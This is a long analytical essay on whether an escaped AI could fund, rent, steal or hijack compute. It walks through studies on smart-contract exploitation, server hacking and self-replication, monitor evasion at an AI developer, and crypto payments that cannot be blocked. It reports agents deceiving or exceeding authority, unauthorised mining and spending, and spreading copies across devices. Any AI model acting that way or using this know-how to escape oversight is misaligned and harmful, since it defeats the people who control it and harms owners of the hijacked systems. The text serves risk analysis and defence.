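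Competition would reduce profits much less for a system that doesn't pay for its compute. If the price of AI work just covers the $24 an hour that an honest seller pays to rent a server, each stolen server earns up to $24 an hour in profit, or about $210,000 a year. Such a system would earn money because it already had hardware, so its growth would depend mainly on how much more hardware it could take and keep.

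There could also be a period when customers still pay human prices for work that AI can do. The freelancers in the Remote Labor Index earned about $24 an hour, and an agent able to match them might cost one to a few dollars an hour. That gap would last until enough companies sold the same service and customers learned to expect the lower price. Businesses often take years to change how they buy, and each improvement in the models opens new kinds of work to AI. This period is probably a rogue AI's best opportunity to earn money lawfully.

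A shortage of compute is less helpful to the AI, because it raises the rent on servers as well as the price of AI work. The AI would gain only if it had already secured servers at the old rent, and a customer with no legal identity would struggle to get a long contract.

Theft can stay profitable for longer than honest work can, because the law keeps most competitors out. But other criminals compete for the same targets, and victims repair their defences.

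### How fast could a profitable fleet grow?

An AI that does make a profit can spend it on more servers. Let each server bring in r dollars an hour and cost p dollars an hour, and let k be the one-off cost of adding another, including deposits, advance rent and setting it up. A fleet of N servers then has N(r − p) dollars left over each hour, which pays for N(r − p)/k new servers. If the AI reinvests everything,

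growth rate = (r − p)/k per hour

doubling time = 0.693 × k/(r − p) hours

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. With r = $30, p = $20 and k = $5,000, the fleet grows by 0.2% an hour and doubles in about 347 hours, or 14 days. A single server takes longer to get started, because it needs 500 hours, or three weeks, to save the first $5,000. After that the new servers contribute as well. Growing from one server to the 1,250 that make up ten thousand processors takes a little over ten doublings, or about five months.

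Small changes in revenue make a large difference, as the table shows for the same costs.

| Revenue per server-hour | Profit per server-hour | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | $10 | 14 days |
| $25 | $5 | 29 days |
| $22 | $2 | 72 days |
| $21 | $1 | 144 days |
| $20 | $0 | No growth |

A one-third fall in revenue is enough to stop growth, although the AI can still pay the rent on its existing servers. Money is then a fully binding constraint, because every dollar the AI loses means fewer new servers.

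Revenue would be unlikely to stay at $30 for ten doublings. At 48 agents per server, 1,250 servers would provide 525 million hours of work a year, about as much as 260,000 full-time workers. The AI would have to double its sales every two weeks to keep its agents busy. It would presumably take the best-paid and easiest jobs first, then accept worse ones or cut its prices to attract customers. Its growth would therefore reduce r even without rivals, and the fleet would stop growing when r fell to p. In a small market, that could happen after a few dozen servers.

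The formula also assumes that every server lasts. Qu and colleagues describe growth as a race in which an AI must start new copies faster than others take existing ones down. This can be included by subtracting the share of servers the AI loses each hour:

growth rate = (r − p)/k − loss rate

In the example, each server needs 500 hours to earn the cost of its replacement. If servers last less than 500 hours on average, the fleet shrinks even though every server makes a profit while it runs. Someone could therefore stop the AI either by reducing its revenue or by having its servers shut down sooner.

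*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) examines whether software agents that pay for their own servers could survive and grow without people after someone starts the first one. The project ran its code against replicas of the Bitcoin network and of the market for rented servers. Such a test can show whether the software manages its money and its copies correctly. But the growth formula assumes that real customers would keep buying what the agents sell, which the test cannot establish.

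### How much could it steal?

Theft is easier to measure when the money is held in software that anyone can copy and test. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves digital money automatically. A flaw in the program may let a thief take the money. In late 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic, built SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. They told AI agents to find and exploit the flaws, and ran every attempt in a simulation so that no real money moved.

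Ten models together broke into 207 of the contracts, which had held $550 million. Some of the real thefts may have been in the models' training data, so the researchers looked separately at contracts that thieves had robbed after the data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 succeeded on 19 of those and took up to $4.6 million in simulated funds. Two flaws accounted for 92% of the total. These figures can't show that the thefts would be profitable, because the researchers chose contracts they knew were vulnerable. A real thief would also have to pay to search contracts that turned out to be sound.

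To include the cost of searching, Xiao and colleagues gave the agents 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. The agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's search cost $3,476 in fees, which left $218, or $109 per flaw. The $218 would pay for about nine hours on a GLM-5.2 server at $24 an hour.

The search could become much cheaper. Over four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70%. If the cost of the whole search fell by the same proportion, it would be about $1,040, leaving a profit of about $2,650, enough for four and a half days of server rent. But the search covered the contracts left after filtering six months of new ones on a single blockchain, and the AI could not rob them again the next week. To keep paying its rent with thefts of this size, it would have to search much more widely or find targets that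 hold more money.

A few very large thefts account for most of the money stolen, so the average is a poor guide to what a lucky or persistent thief would get. In November 2025 an attacker took more than $120 million from Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange service, and North Korean hackers have stolen larger sums. At $3 per processor-hour, $120 million would rent one GLM-5.2 server for more than 500 years, or ten thousand processors for five and a half months. An AI that wanted only to keep running would need no more income after one such theft, though the money would not pay for training a frontier successor.

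Competition also affects theft. Four days after an agent found one of the two new flaws in the simulation, a real attacker used the same flaw to take about $1,000. A security researcher rescued the money that the other flaw had put at risk. Owners can also run the same models on their contracts before releasing them. In this study, that cost an average of $1.22 per contract. Simulated takings from the more recent contracts doubled every 1.3 months over the year before the study, but Xiao and colleagues expect that trend to level off. As more people search for flaws, the easy ones should disappear or go to whoever looks first.

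Income from fraud is harder to estimate, because researchers can test thefts on a copy of a blockchain but can't let an AI defraud real people. To cover a GLM-5.2 server, an AI would need to take about $580 a day from its victims, which seems small next to what human fraudsters take. Its 48 agents could talk to many people at once. But the AI would have to receive the money somewhere and move it before a bank or a victim reversed the payment.

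### What have AI systems done without instructions?

Most of this evidence concerns what AI can do when someone asks it to. Xiao and colleagues told their agents to find exploits, and Automaton's designers made survival its purpose. Masumori and colleagues gave their agents no tasks, but they removed an instruction not to pursue self-preservation or resources and told the agents they were artificial life. The agents then did much more on their own initiative. The researchers also made other changes during the run and say they can't separate the effects.

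A developer who posts as Vechen has claimed a case closer to spontaneous earning. According to the Korean news site OhmyNews, he told several models that their owner had died and that they needed nobody's permission. One of them, Google's Gemini 4 Neon, opened a new cryptocurrency wallet, put about 40 other agents to work and won roughly $5 in online competitions within 30 hours. Nobody appears to have verified this. The model ran inside software the developer had designed for agents that plan their own schedules, which may have made such behaviour more likely. If the account is accurate, the agents together earned about 17 cents an hour, less than a single agent on a shared server would cost.

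OpenAI reported that an agent spent test tokens from a wallet it had no permission to use. Test tokens are for testing software and normally have no cash value, so the agent gained no purchasing power. The case is evidence that an agent may use funds without permission when it has access to them, but we can infer little from it about whether an agent could obtain real money.

The clearest example is ROME, an agent model described in *Let It Flow* (2025). Researchers connected with the Chinese company Alibaba trained it by letting it carry out tasks in closed-off test environments. During training, it diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations for a blockchain in return for coins, although none of its tasks called for mining.

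Mining on rented processors rarely pays, because if it earned more than the rent, the owners would mine instead of renting them out. It made sense for ROME only because somebody else was paying for the hardware. An AI that controlled such hardware and wanted to run more copies of itself would usually do better to run them there than to mine coins and rent other processors with the proceeds. Mining would be useful mainly for buying things the stolen hardware couldn't provide, such as a person's work, or for building up a reserve before the owner took the hardware back.

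## If it had money, could sellers refuse it compute?

An escaped AI that had earned or stolen money would still have to buy or rent processors. It would need a way to pay, a seller with processors to spare, and usually an identity that the seller would accept. If it lacked any of these, more money would not help.

### Paying without a bank

Banks that hold ordinary money can identify their customers, halt payments and freeze accounts. Governments use these powers against money laundering and terrorist financing. Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that cryptocurrency removes them. The computers that maintain a blockchain jointly validate each transaction, so no company has to approve a payment, and in general nobody can freeze an account or reverse a transfer. Accounts are addresses derived from cryptographic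 keys and carry no names. Software that holds the key can therefore keep and send money without any institution's consent.

*Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) reports that agents already pay for things this way, mostly in stablecoins and usually within limits their operators set. Marino and Juels mention a payment standard, x402, that lets websites charge agents in stablecoins, and several companies offer products that connect agents to ordinary bank accounts and card networks.

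The company that issues a stablecoin can block an address and freeze or confiscate the coins held there, which restores some of the control that other cryptocurrencies remove. Marino and Juels point out that money launderers like stablecoins anyway, so the control has limits. Bitcoin has no issuer, but its price moves too much for everyday payments. Wu cites an experiment that put open-ended decisions about money to 36 language models. For payments, 53% chose stablecoins, and for long-term savings, 79% chose Bitcoin. If an AI saved in Bitcoin and paid in stablecoins, an issuer could freeze only the money the AI was about to spend.

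Marino and Juels also want developers to treat mere access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability. They reason that it is so easy to swap for goods and services that acquiring it is "virtually indistinguishable" from acquiring resources. For compute, this is the weakest step in their argument. They say themselves that governments can exert control where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, goods or services, and a company that rents out servers is one of those places. They think users can often get around controls at exchanges, but a seller that insists on knowing who its customers are can refuse payment in any currency.

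Irreversible payments can hurt the AI too. An attacker once tricked a popular agent called AIxbt into sending away $100,000 in cryptocurrency, according to Marino and Juels. A dishonest seller could likewise take a month's rent in advance and never provide the server, and a rogue AI would have no bank or court to turn to.

### Who has processors to sell

Five companies own most of the world's AI processors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone owns about 25% of global AI compute, or the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, which puts the world total near 20 million. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

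If these five companies refused a customer, most of the world's supply would be unavailable to it. Much of that supply is not offered to new customers anyway. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by owner rather than by user, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies. Meta uses its own chips and has no cloud business.

The other 29%, equivalent to about 5.8 million H100s, belongs to Chinese firms, specialist cloud companies, Elon Musk's xAI and many owners that Epoch AI groups as "Other". An H200 counts as one H100 in this measure, so 1% of the remainder would be 58,000 processors, nearly six times the ten thousand that a rogue AI with 60,000 agents would need. The market is highly concentrated, but there is more than enough compute outside the largest companies for a buyer of this size.

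These figures also leave out gaming cards, which can run small models. Chinese companies bought more than a million gaming and workstation cards from Nvidia in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Older data-centre chips also stay in use. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it, after which the chip typically does other work. As the largest buyers replace their hardware, more used processors may go to small owners.

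Small sellers of compute probably have fewer staff to examine customers than Google does, and more reason to accept anyone who pays, though there is little evidence on how carefully they check. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* describes a broker, San Francisco Compute, whose technology chief travels the world looking for spare processors. One promising data centre turned out to be servers in what looked like a converted chicken coop. Desperate start-ups have signed with providers that lack proper security, while others that bought too much compute resell what they don't need.

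An AI with a digital wallet could use the markets that take payment in crypto tokens, but they are small. Wu reports that one of them, io.net, lists 327,000 registered devices, including fake ones from an attack in 2024, and that only 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day. A rogue AI that wanted ten thousand processors would need more devices than the network has active. Another market, Akash, earned about $1 million from rentals in the first quarter of 2025. At $3 per processor-hour, that would pay for about 150 processors running throughout the quarter, or 19 servers of the kind that GLM-5.2 needs.

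### Waiting in line with money in hand

For much of 2026, even well-funded, legitimate companies could not get the compute they wanted. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from a Washington think tank, identified chip production as the binding constraint on building more AI compute. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI chips, said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what it could produce. A new factory takes two to four years to build, and customers had already booked all the output of one planned Arizona plant when construction had not yet begun. Long contracts cover so much of the existing capacity that CNAS describes additional capacity as unavailable at any price.

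The shortage also affected renters. SemiAnalysis reported that short-notice rentals of every type of AI processor had sold out in early 2026. One start-up funded by Y Combinator needed 120 processors, which is only 15 servers, for two months. It could not find a suitable contract, even though it had a legal identity and a well-known investor.

In India, start-ups often receive free cloud credits on top of their funding, yet processors can take three or four months to arrive. Founders and investors there said the constraint had shifted from what a company could afford to what it could get (Kawale and Srivastav, 2026, *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip*). For other computing equipment, waits have grown from 30–45 days to as much as 18 months, according to Network World's *IT infrastructure shortages are real and lasting. Here’s how to cope* (2026).

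Sellers used the shortage to choose their customers. Exame's *Startups sufocadas* (2026) reported from Brazil that Microsoft would rent out Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips only to customers that took at least 1,000 of them for a year, and that it gave priority to the roughly 1,000 companies that spent the most on its cloud. Other cloud providers began to require multiyear contracts with up to 30% of the cost paid in advance. They sometimes also required a guarantor who would pay if the customer could not, and a rogue AI would find a guarantor harder to get than the money for a deposit.

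The deposit alone would slow a growing fleet considerably. In the earlier growth example, each server took $5,000 to add and earned $10 an hour after rent, so the fleet doubled every 14 days. Now suppose that the seller wants a one-year contract and takes 30% of the rent in advance to cover the last months. At $20 an hour the year's rent is $175,200, so the deposit is about $52,600. If this replaces the $5,000, the doubling time becomes

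0.693 × 52,600/10 ≈ 3,650 hours

or about five months. Money is still the binding constraint in this example, but the seller's terms have made it bind about ten times as tightly.

These terms may not last. The Information reported unsold servers and falling rents at the end of November, which suggests that some sellers were already looking for customers. Supply is also growing, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that newly sold computing capacity doubles every nine months. A seller with unused servers has less reason to require a guarantor or question customers closely.

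### What sellers have to ask

Banks have to find out who their customers are, and in January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out computing power over the internet. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) summarises the proposal. American providers and their foreign resellers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers used their servers to train large AI models. The Secretary of Commerce could grant exemptions and restrict or ban customers from certain countries.

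According to the National Law Review, the proposal drew on Donald Trump's January 2021 presidential order on malicious cyber activity and Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Two months later, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA archive of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as proposed and not enacted.

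Even if the rule were in force, it would be poorly suited to stopping a rogue AI from renting compute. The reporting duty covers large training runs, so it could catch an attempt to train a successor, but not a server that only runs GLM-5.2 for 48 agents. The identity check would apply to much smaller customers, but only foreign ones, and it would establish only which person or company was behind an account. An AI with willing human backers could rent in their names, and the check would confirm their identities without detecting the AI.

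According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), US export controls restrict which chips companies may sell to China, but Chinese customers may generally rent the same chips in other countries, subject to limits on their use and screening against sanctions lists. This screening stops only customers who are already on a list. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without some form of customer checks, the US government cannot know how China uses compute or how people get around the existing controls.

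Sellers can impose conditions without waiting for a law. Tom's Hardware, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that Nvidia told its cloud partners to provide at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms. Nvidia also more than halved its list of authorised Asian buyers and required prospective cloud partners in Southeast Asia to use its tracking software. It has neither confirmed nor denied the 51% rule. If the report is right, a chip maker can influence who rents its processors long after selling them, and could refuse a category of customers sooner than legislation could. But nationality is much easier to check than whether the customer is an AI.

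### Would small purchases slip through?

People who have thought about escaped AI disagree about how well sellers could keep compute from an AI that had money. Some argue that it would be relatively easy to stop an AI from paying for compute, even though crime is hard to stop. They add that the more copies an AI runs, the easier it is to detect and therefore to shut down. The concentrated ownership of compute supports their view, since only a few companies would need to cooperate to cut off most of the supply.

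Others answer that the purchases an AI would need to make to keep running are too small and scattered to police. Nobody keeps track of all the world's gaming cards and data-centre processors, and some sellers ask for very little identification. If the United States and its allies tightened their rules, other countries might keep looser ones to attract business. A single server also uses too little electricity to stand out.

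The second group doubts only that anyone could eliminate a rogue AI completely. Its members do not expect the AI to obtain even 5% of the world's processors. They think the world could shut it out of most of the supply, and that its position would worsen as governments and companies became more careful with new chips. So both sides could accept that an AI might keep a few servers running but fail to build a large fleet.

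They disagree mainly about whether finding one purchase would lead to the others. Suppose each server has a 1% chance of being discovered in any month. A single server then has an 89% chance of lasting a year (0.99^12 ≈ 0.89). If the AI has 20 servers and nothing connects them, it can expect to lose about two in a year, which it could easily replace. If finding one exposes them all, the AI keeps its fleet for the year only if all 20 go unnoticed, and the chance of that is about 9% (0.99^240). With 1,250 servers linked this way, the chance of getting through even one month is less than one in 100,000.

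The 1% figure is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. A larger operation is riskier for the AI only to the extent that its purchases share something an investigator can follow, such as a payment trail, a supplier or a human helper. This makes cooperation between sellers more valuable than it looks. A provider that removes a suspicious customer deprives the AI of one server, but may deprive it of many more by telling other sellers what it found.

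Spreading purchases across sellers would not overcome a shortage either. An AI would need about 133 processors from each of the 75 providers whose advertised prices Sarı tracks to assemble ten thousand, slightly more than the order that Y Combinator's start-up could not place.

### Smuggled chips as a test

Chip smuggling gives some idea of how much compute a buyer can get despite determined efforts to block sales. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

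Epoch AI's estimate combines two methods. In the first, it adds up the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, assuming a detection rate between 10% and 80%. In the second, it multiplies the number of sellers inside China by the amount each probably sold. The methods give medians of 530,000 and 700,000, respectively. These agree fairly well, but both depend on guesses about what investigators and reporters missed.

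China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this gap as consistent with smuggling. An earlier search of three Chinese online marketplaces found 132 listings for restricted chips, according to CNAS (2025).

A leak of 3% of world supply would be enormous for a rogue AI. Ten thousand processors is about 1.5% of Epoch AI's central estimate, and eight is a negligible share. The controls may have done a lot to hold back China's AI industry as a whole, but they let through far more processors than an AI would need to keep running or to build a fairly large fleet.

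But smugglers have advantages that a rogue AI would lack. They are people with companies and warehouses, they sell to a huge market, and reselling the chips inside China is legal. A rogue AI would have to find such people and pay them, or persuade backers to do the work. So the smuggling total is better evidence of how much can get past a ban on sales to a whole country than of how much compute an AI could buy.

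The known cases also show that large deals attract attention but aren't always stopped. Two alleged operations, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the diverted compute on Epoch AI's list. One broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation, yet Epoch AI still counts the 2,400 chips as smuggled. However, once investigators catch a repeat offender, they can often trace earlier deals, which is a reason Epoch AI gives for assuming a higher detection rate than for some other illegal trades. Such links between purchases would also put a large fleet at risk.

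### When money stops being enough

Even when some sellers ignore a refusal to supply a buyer, it can still hurt the buyer, because those willing to sell charge more. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips may resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Recently, a rack of B300 chips that costs about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China, almost five times as much.

If a rogue AI faced a similar markup on rent, the effect would depend on the AI's aim. In the growth example, a 50% markup takes the whole profit and stops the growth, even though every seller of last resort is still willing to deal. An AI that wanted only to keep running would fare better. Doubling the rent on a GLM-5.2 server raises the cost of each agent to between $1 and $2.30 an hour. That is a problem if competition has driven down the price of the AI's work, but an AI with savings from a large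 theft could still afford it.

The table compares the purchases from the earlier cost estimates with a world stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents. The last column is a judgement about an escaped AI without human backers, in a market somewhat less tight than in early 2026.

| Purchase | Share of world stock | What would probably run out first |
|---|---|---|
| One gaming card for a small model | Not counted | Money |
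| 8 processors for GLM-5.2 | 0.00004% | Money |
| 40 processors for a frontier model | 0.0002% | Money, or a seller with five servers free |
| 10,000 processors for a large fleet | 0.05% | Sellers willing to sign a contract |
| 100,000 processors to train a successor | 0.5% | Available supply, then permission |

The main constraint probably shifts from money to sellers' permission somewhere between a few servers and a few hundred. Below that range, an AI can rent by the hour from many sellers, and a defender would have to get nearly all of them to check their customers to refuse it compute. Above it, the AI needs multi-year contracts, and sellers want to know who will be responsible for paying. At the scale needed to train a successor, it would compete with the largest technology companies for chips that TSMC has not yet made, and another hundred million dollars might only get it a later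 place in the queue.

A surplus of chips would raise the whole range, because sellers would drop their minimum orders and deposits, and an AI with enough money could grow further before anyone asked for a guarantor. The 2026 shortage had the side effect of restricting unknown buyers, which no law required. If the shortage ends before customer checks are in place, the same money will get a rogue AI more compute than it would have in 2026.

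## Could it take compute without paying?

An AI that took compute without paying would not need $24 an hour for a GLM-5.2 server, or a seller willing to deal with it. It could use its developer's machines, break into servers elsewhere, spread across cheap household devices, or run up charges on another customer's account.

### The developer's own machines

An agent working inside an AI company already has processors within reach. METR found that agents at the four companies it studied could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. But according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going once the company made shutting it down a high priority.

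The amount of compute agents could take was modest. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) explains that they could take roughly as much as the employee they were working for could use. METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for weaknesses that a hostile Claude model might exploit. He found that an unmonitored deployment could be large enough to run about one copy of an existing frontier model. If that takes 40 processors, renting the same compute would cost $120 to $275 an hour, or $20,000 to $46,000 a week.

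Agents have struggled to earn anything like that. 80,000 Hours mentions a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in four runs. For a model at that level, taking a week of its developer's compute would probably be easier than earning enough to rent compute for a week.

Agents also have a reason to take extra compute, because developers reward them for finishing tasks and often limit the compute they may use. METR found that agents on hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish, or to appear to have finished. But outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. An agent that takes processors to complete a task has little use for them afterwards, so this motive is more likely to lead to small, brief thefts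 than to a lasting fleet. ROME's cryptocurrency mining is harder to explain this way, because it served none of ROME's tasks.

Rein thought that a hostile model would have a good chance of getting away with any single action. But it would have to take many actions to achieve much, and he expected the company to notice within a few days, or weeks at most. The models were also bad at concealment. Rein wrote 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting past Anthropic's monitoring, and the best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart.

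Rein disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but METR says they would have caught him almost immediately if they had also read his notes. This matters because the most capable models work through hard problems in written language, which a company can monitor. Rein was standing in for a model and worked at only one of the four companies, so his success shows what a skilled person could do there in early 2026. A model with better judgement might last longer than he expected.

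More money would not help an AI in this position, because it is limited by how long it can go unnoticed. If it kept its 40 processors for three weeks, it would use $60,000 to $139,000 worth of compute without making a payment that a bank could block. But the company's billing records would show the extra use, and 80,000 Hours lists billing records among the evidence that a rogue agent would have to reconcile with its cover story. Financial records can therefore help to find a rogue AI even when cutting off its funds would not stop it.

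The AI would need its weights to leave the company and keep running as the same model. Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to model weights. In May 2026 Google DeepMind planned to introduce a similar rule, and 80,000 Hours knew of no such protection at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek.

### Servers that belong to other people

An AI that breaks into an outside server has to copy a model onto it, get the model running and keep its access. The UK's AI Security Institute built *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) to test these abilities. Its 201 tasks cover how an agent obtains resources, gets hold of model weights, copies itself onto new compute and stays there.

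No model could do everything the test required. According to the AI Security Institute, models were consistently good at obtaining compute, for example by finding their way around a cloud provider's website, but they struggled to copy themselves onto that compute and keep their access. So in 2025 renting a server was already one of the easier steps for an agent that could pay.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, where passing meant having a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds only 7% of the time meets that standard. The institute cautioned that a model able to do every task separately might still fail to do them in sequence.

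A year later, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told agents to break into a server, install a working copy of a model on it and leave the copy able to do the same. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The table gives results for six of the ten models, with and without the runs in which the model refused the task.

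| Model | Success rate, excluding refusals | Success rate, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, open-weight | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, open-weight | 33% | 27% |

A rogue AI would not refuse, so the middle column is the better guide to what one could do. However, only the Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed the weights of Qwen3.5-122B while they kept running on their developers' servers.

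Most of the models had more trouble with the steps after breaking in than with the break-in itself. Qwen3.5-122B took full control of the server in 64% of the runs it did not refuse, but got a copy working in only 19%. Air and colleagues attribute most of the later failures to practical problems, such as transfers that ran out of time, and they did not try to tune the software around the models. These problems are probably easier to fix than a lack of skill.

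In the most striking run, Qwen3.6-27B started on one machine with a single instruction and spread to three more, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened, and the last copy was ready to continue when the researchers stopped it. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. Air and colleagues compare this with the ten days that a typical company takes to detect an intrusion, according to the security firm Mandiant.

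The test conditions helped the agents a lot. The researchers built the target servers with one easy flaw in each and none of the defences a company would normally add. They told the agent which machine to attack, stored login details in places where real websites rarely keep them, and gave every target suitable processors and enough disk space. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought it was too soon to panic, although one, Casanova-Mazet, regarded the rise from 6% to 81% in under a year as new.

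A population of copies grows only if each copy produces more than one other, on average, before someone removes it. A copy that survives for ten days and makes one attempt an hour has 240 attempts, so it needs a success rate of just over 1 in 240, or about 0.4%. The success rates in the experiment were many times higher, but they applied to a server that the researchers had already chosen, while an escaped AI would spend most of its time looking for one. Nobody has measured how often an hour of searching would lead to a vulnerable server with the right processors, and the rate could easily be less than 1 in 240.

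Air and colleagues also think that finding such servers would be the main bottleneck, since few internet-facing machines have suitable processors. Ten days may also be too optimistic for the AI, because a model occupying an expensive processor is much more conspicuous than an intruder who quietly reads files. Customers were waiting for processors for most of 2026, so an owner would have had good reason to ask why one was running a job that nobody recognized.

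How hard it would be to take enough compute without paying depends largely on the size of the model. Qwen3.6-27B fits on one A100, a data-centre processor from 2020 that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. GLM-5.2 needs eight H200s, and a frontier model needs about 40, connected to each other. To run a frontier model on stolen hardware, an AI would have to break into something much more like a data centre and displace a paying customer.

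There is little evidence that current models would try any of this unprompted. Air and colleagues report that the AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication, even as success on its tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. People could also release a self-replicating AI on purpose. Air and colleagues note that self-spreading malware is already routine, and that criminals and state-aligned groups have reasons to deploy an AI version. They think an AI acting on its own would face more obstacles, because it would first have to obtain or recreate its weights. An AI that people released might start with human backers, or escape from people who thought they controlled it.

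### Televisions, ovens and other household devices

Cheap connected devices are plentiful and not well guarded, unlike expensive processors, which are scarce and watched by their owners. Anthropic studied whether an AI could run on such devices. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) states that small models might be months away from copying themselves across them. This estimate is based on separate experiments, none of which showed a small model completing the whole process.

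The experiment with 15 Android TV boxes tested whether such hardware could run a useful model. Each box had 4 GB of memory, ran two layers of the 26-billion-parameter model and passed the result on. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 33,700 a day.

At that rate, the boxes are almost worthless as a substitute for rented compute. If the same model runs at 100 tokens a second on a rented gaming card, which costs about 27 cents an hour, the card does as much work as 256 groups of 15 boxes, or 3,840 boxes. An AI that hijacks one group therefore saves a tenth of a cent an hour. The setup work that Anthropic expected to take the boxes 71 to 150 hours would take the card 17 to 35 minutes.

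Large numbers of boxes would make up for some of this. Criminals have assembled large networks of hijacked devices, called botnets. One of them, Kimwolf, infected more than two million devices, mostly Android TV boxes, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), while Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* puts it at more than 1.8 million. Two million boxes in groups of 15 could produce as many tokens as 520 gaming cards, which would cost about $1.25 million a year to rent. But each group would still be as slow as before, so an AI could use them for many separate tasks that weren't urgent, but not for a single task that needed quick answers.

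A model spread over several machines also stops when one of them does. If each machine has a 1% chance of being unplugged or restarted on a given day, a group of 15 has an 86% chance of running all day without interruption. GLM-5.2 would take up 372 GB even at half a byte per parameter, so it would need at least 93 machines, and the chance would fall to 39%. The AI could keep spare copies of each part, but that would use more of the memory it was already short of.

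In the other main experiment, Zhou and Freeman created eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud, placed an agent on one and told it to spread to the others. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the remaining one. Tom's Hardware notes that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout, because the simulated devices were too small for it. It installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, on the devices. No other open-weight model completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it.

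Small models did better at single steps. One with 9 billion parameters started a working model on eight of nine types of hardware, including an Apple computer and a gaming PC. Nolan reports that in another test, small models left notes for later copies of themselves, and their success rate at setting up rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Unlike ordinary malware, which follows the instructions its author wrote, a population of models that learned from its own failures could keep improving after its author stopped working on it.

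### What the critics dispute

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, called the spreading experiment "engineered to succeed". He noted that the researchers' own software started the agents, the researchers told them to spread, and the target devices required no password. Townhall's *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026) quotes Ravid Shwartz Ziv, a researcher at Meta, making similar points. He found the engineering interesting but saw no evidence yet of AI spreading by itself in the real world.

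The instruction to spread is the weakest of these objections. It would be a serious flaw in a study of models' goals, but Zhou and Freeman were testing ability, and a rogue AI trying to grow would not need the instruction. The missing password is a stronger objection. Many household devices are very poorly protected, as the size of Kimwolf shows, but an AI that had to get past even a weak login on most of them would spread more slowly than one that faced no logins.

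Zhou and Freeman concede that their result is an upper limit on real-world success, because breaking in took no skill in their experiments. They also accept that the smallest model able to complete the sequence is still much larger than the largest model that cheap devices can hold. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* quotes them as saying that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator", and The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) adds that the experiments did not show a model spreading through commercial data centres.

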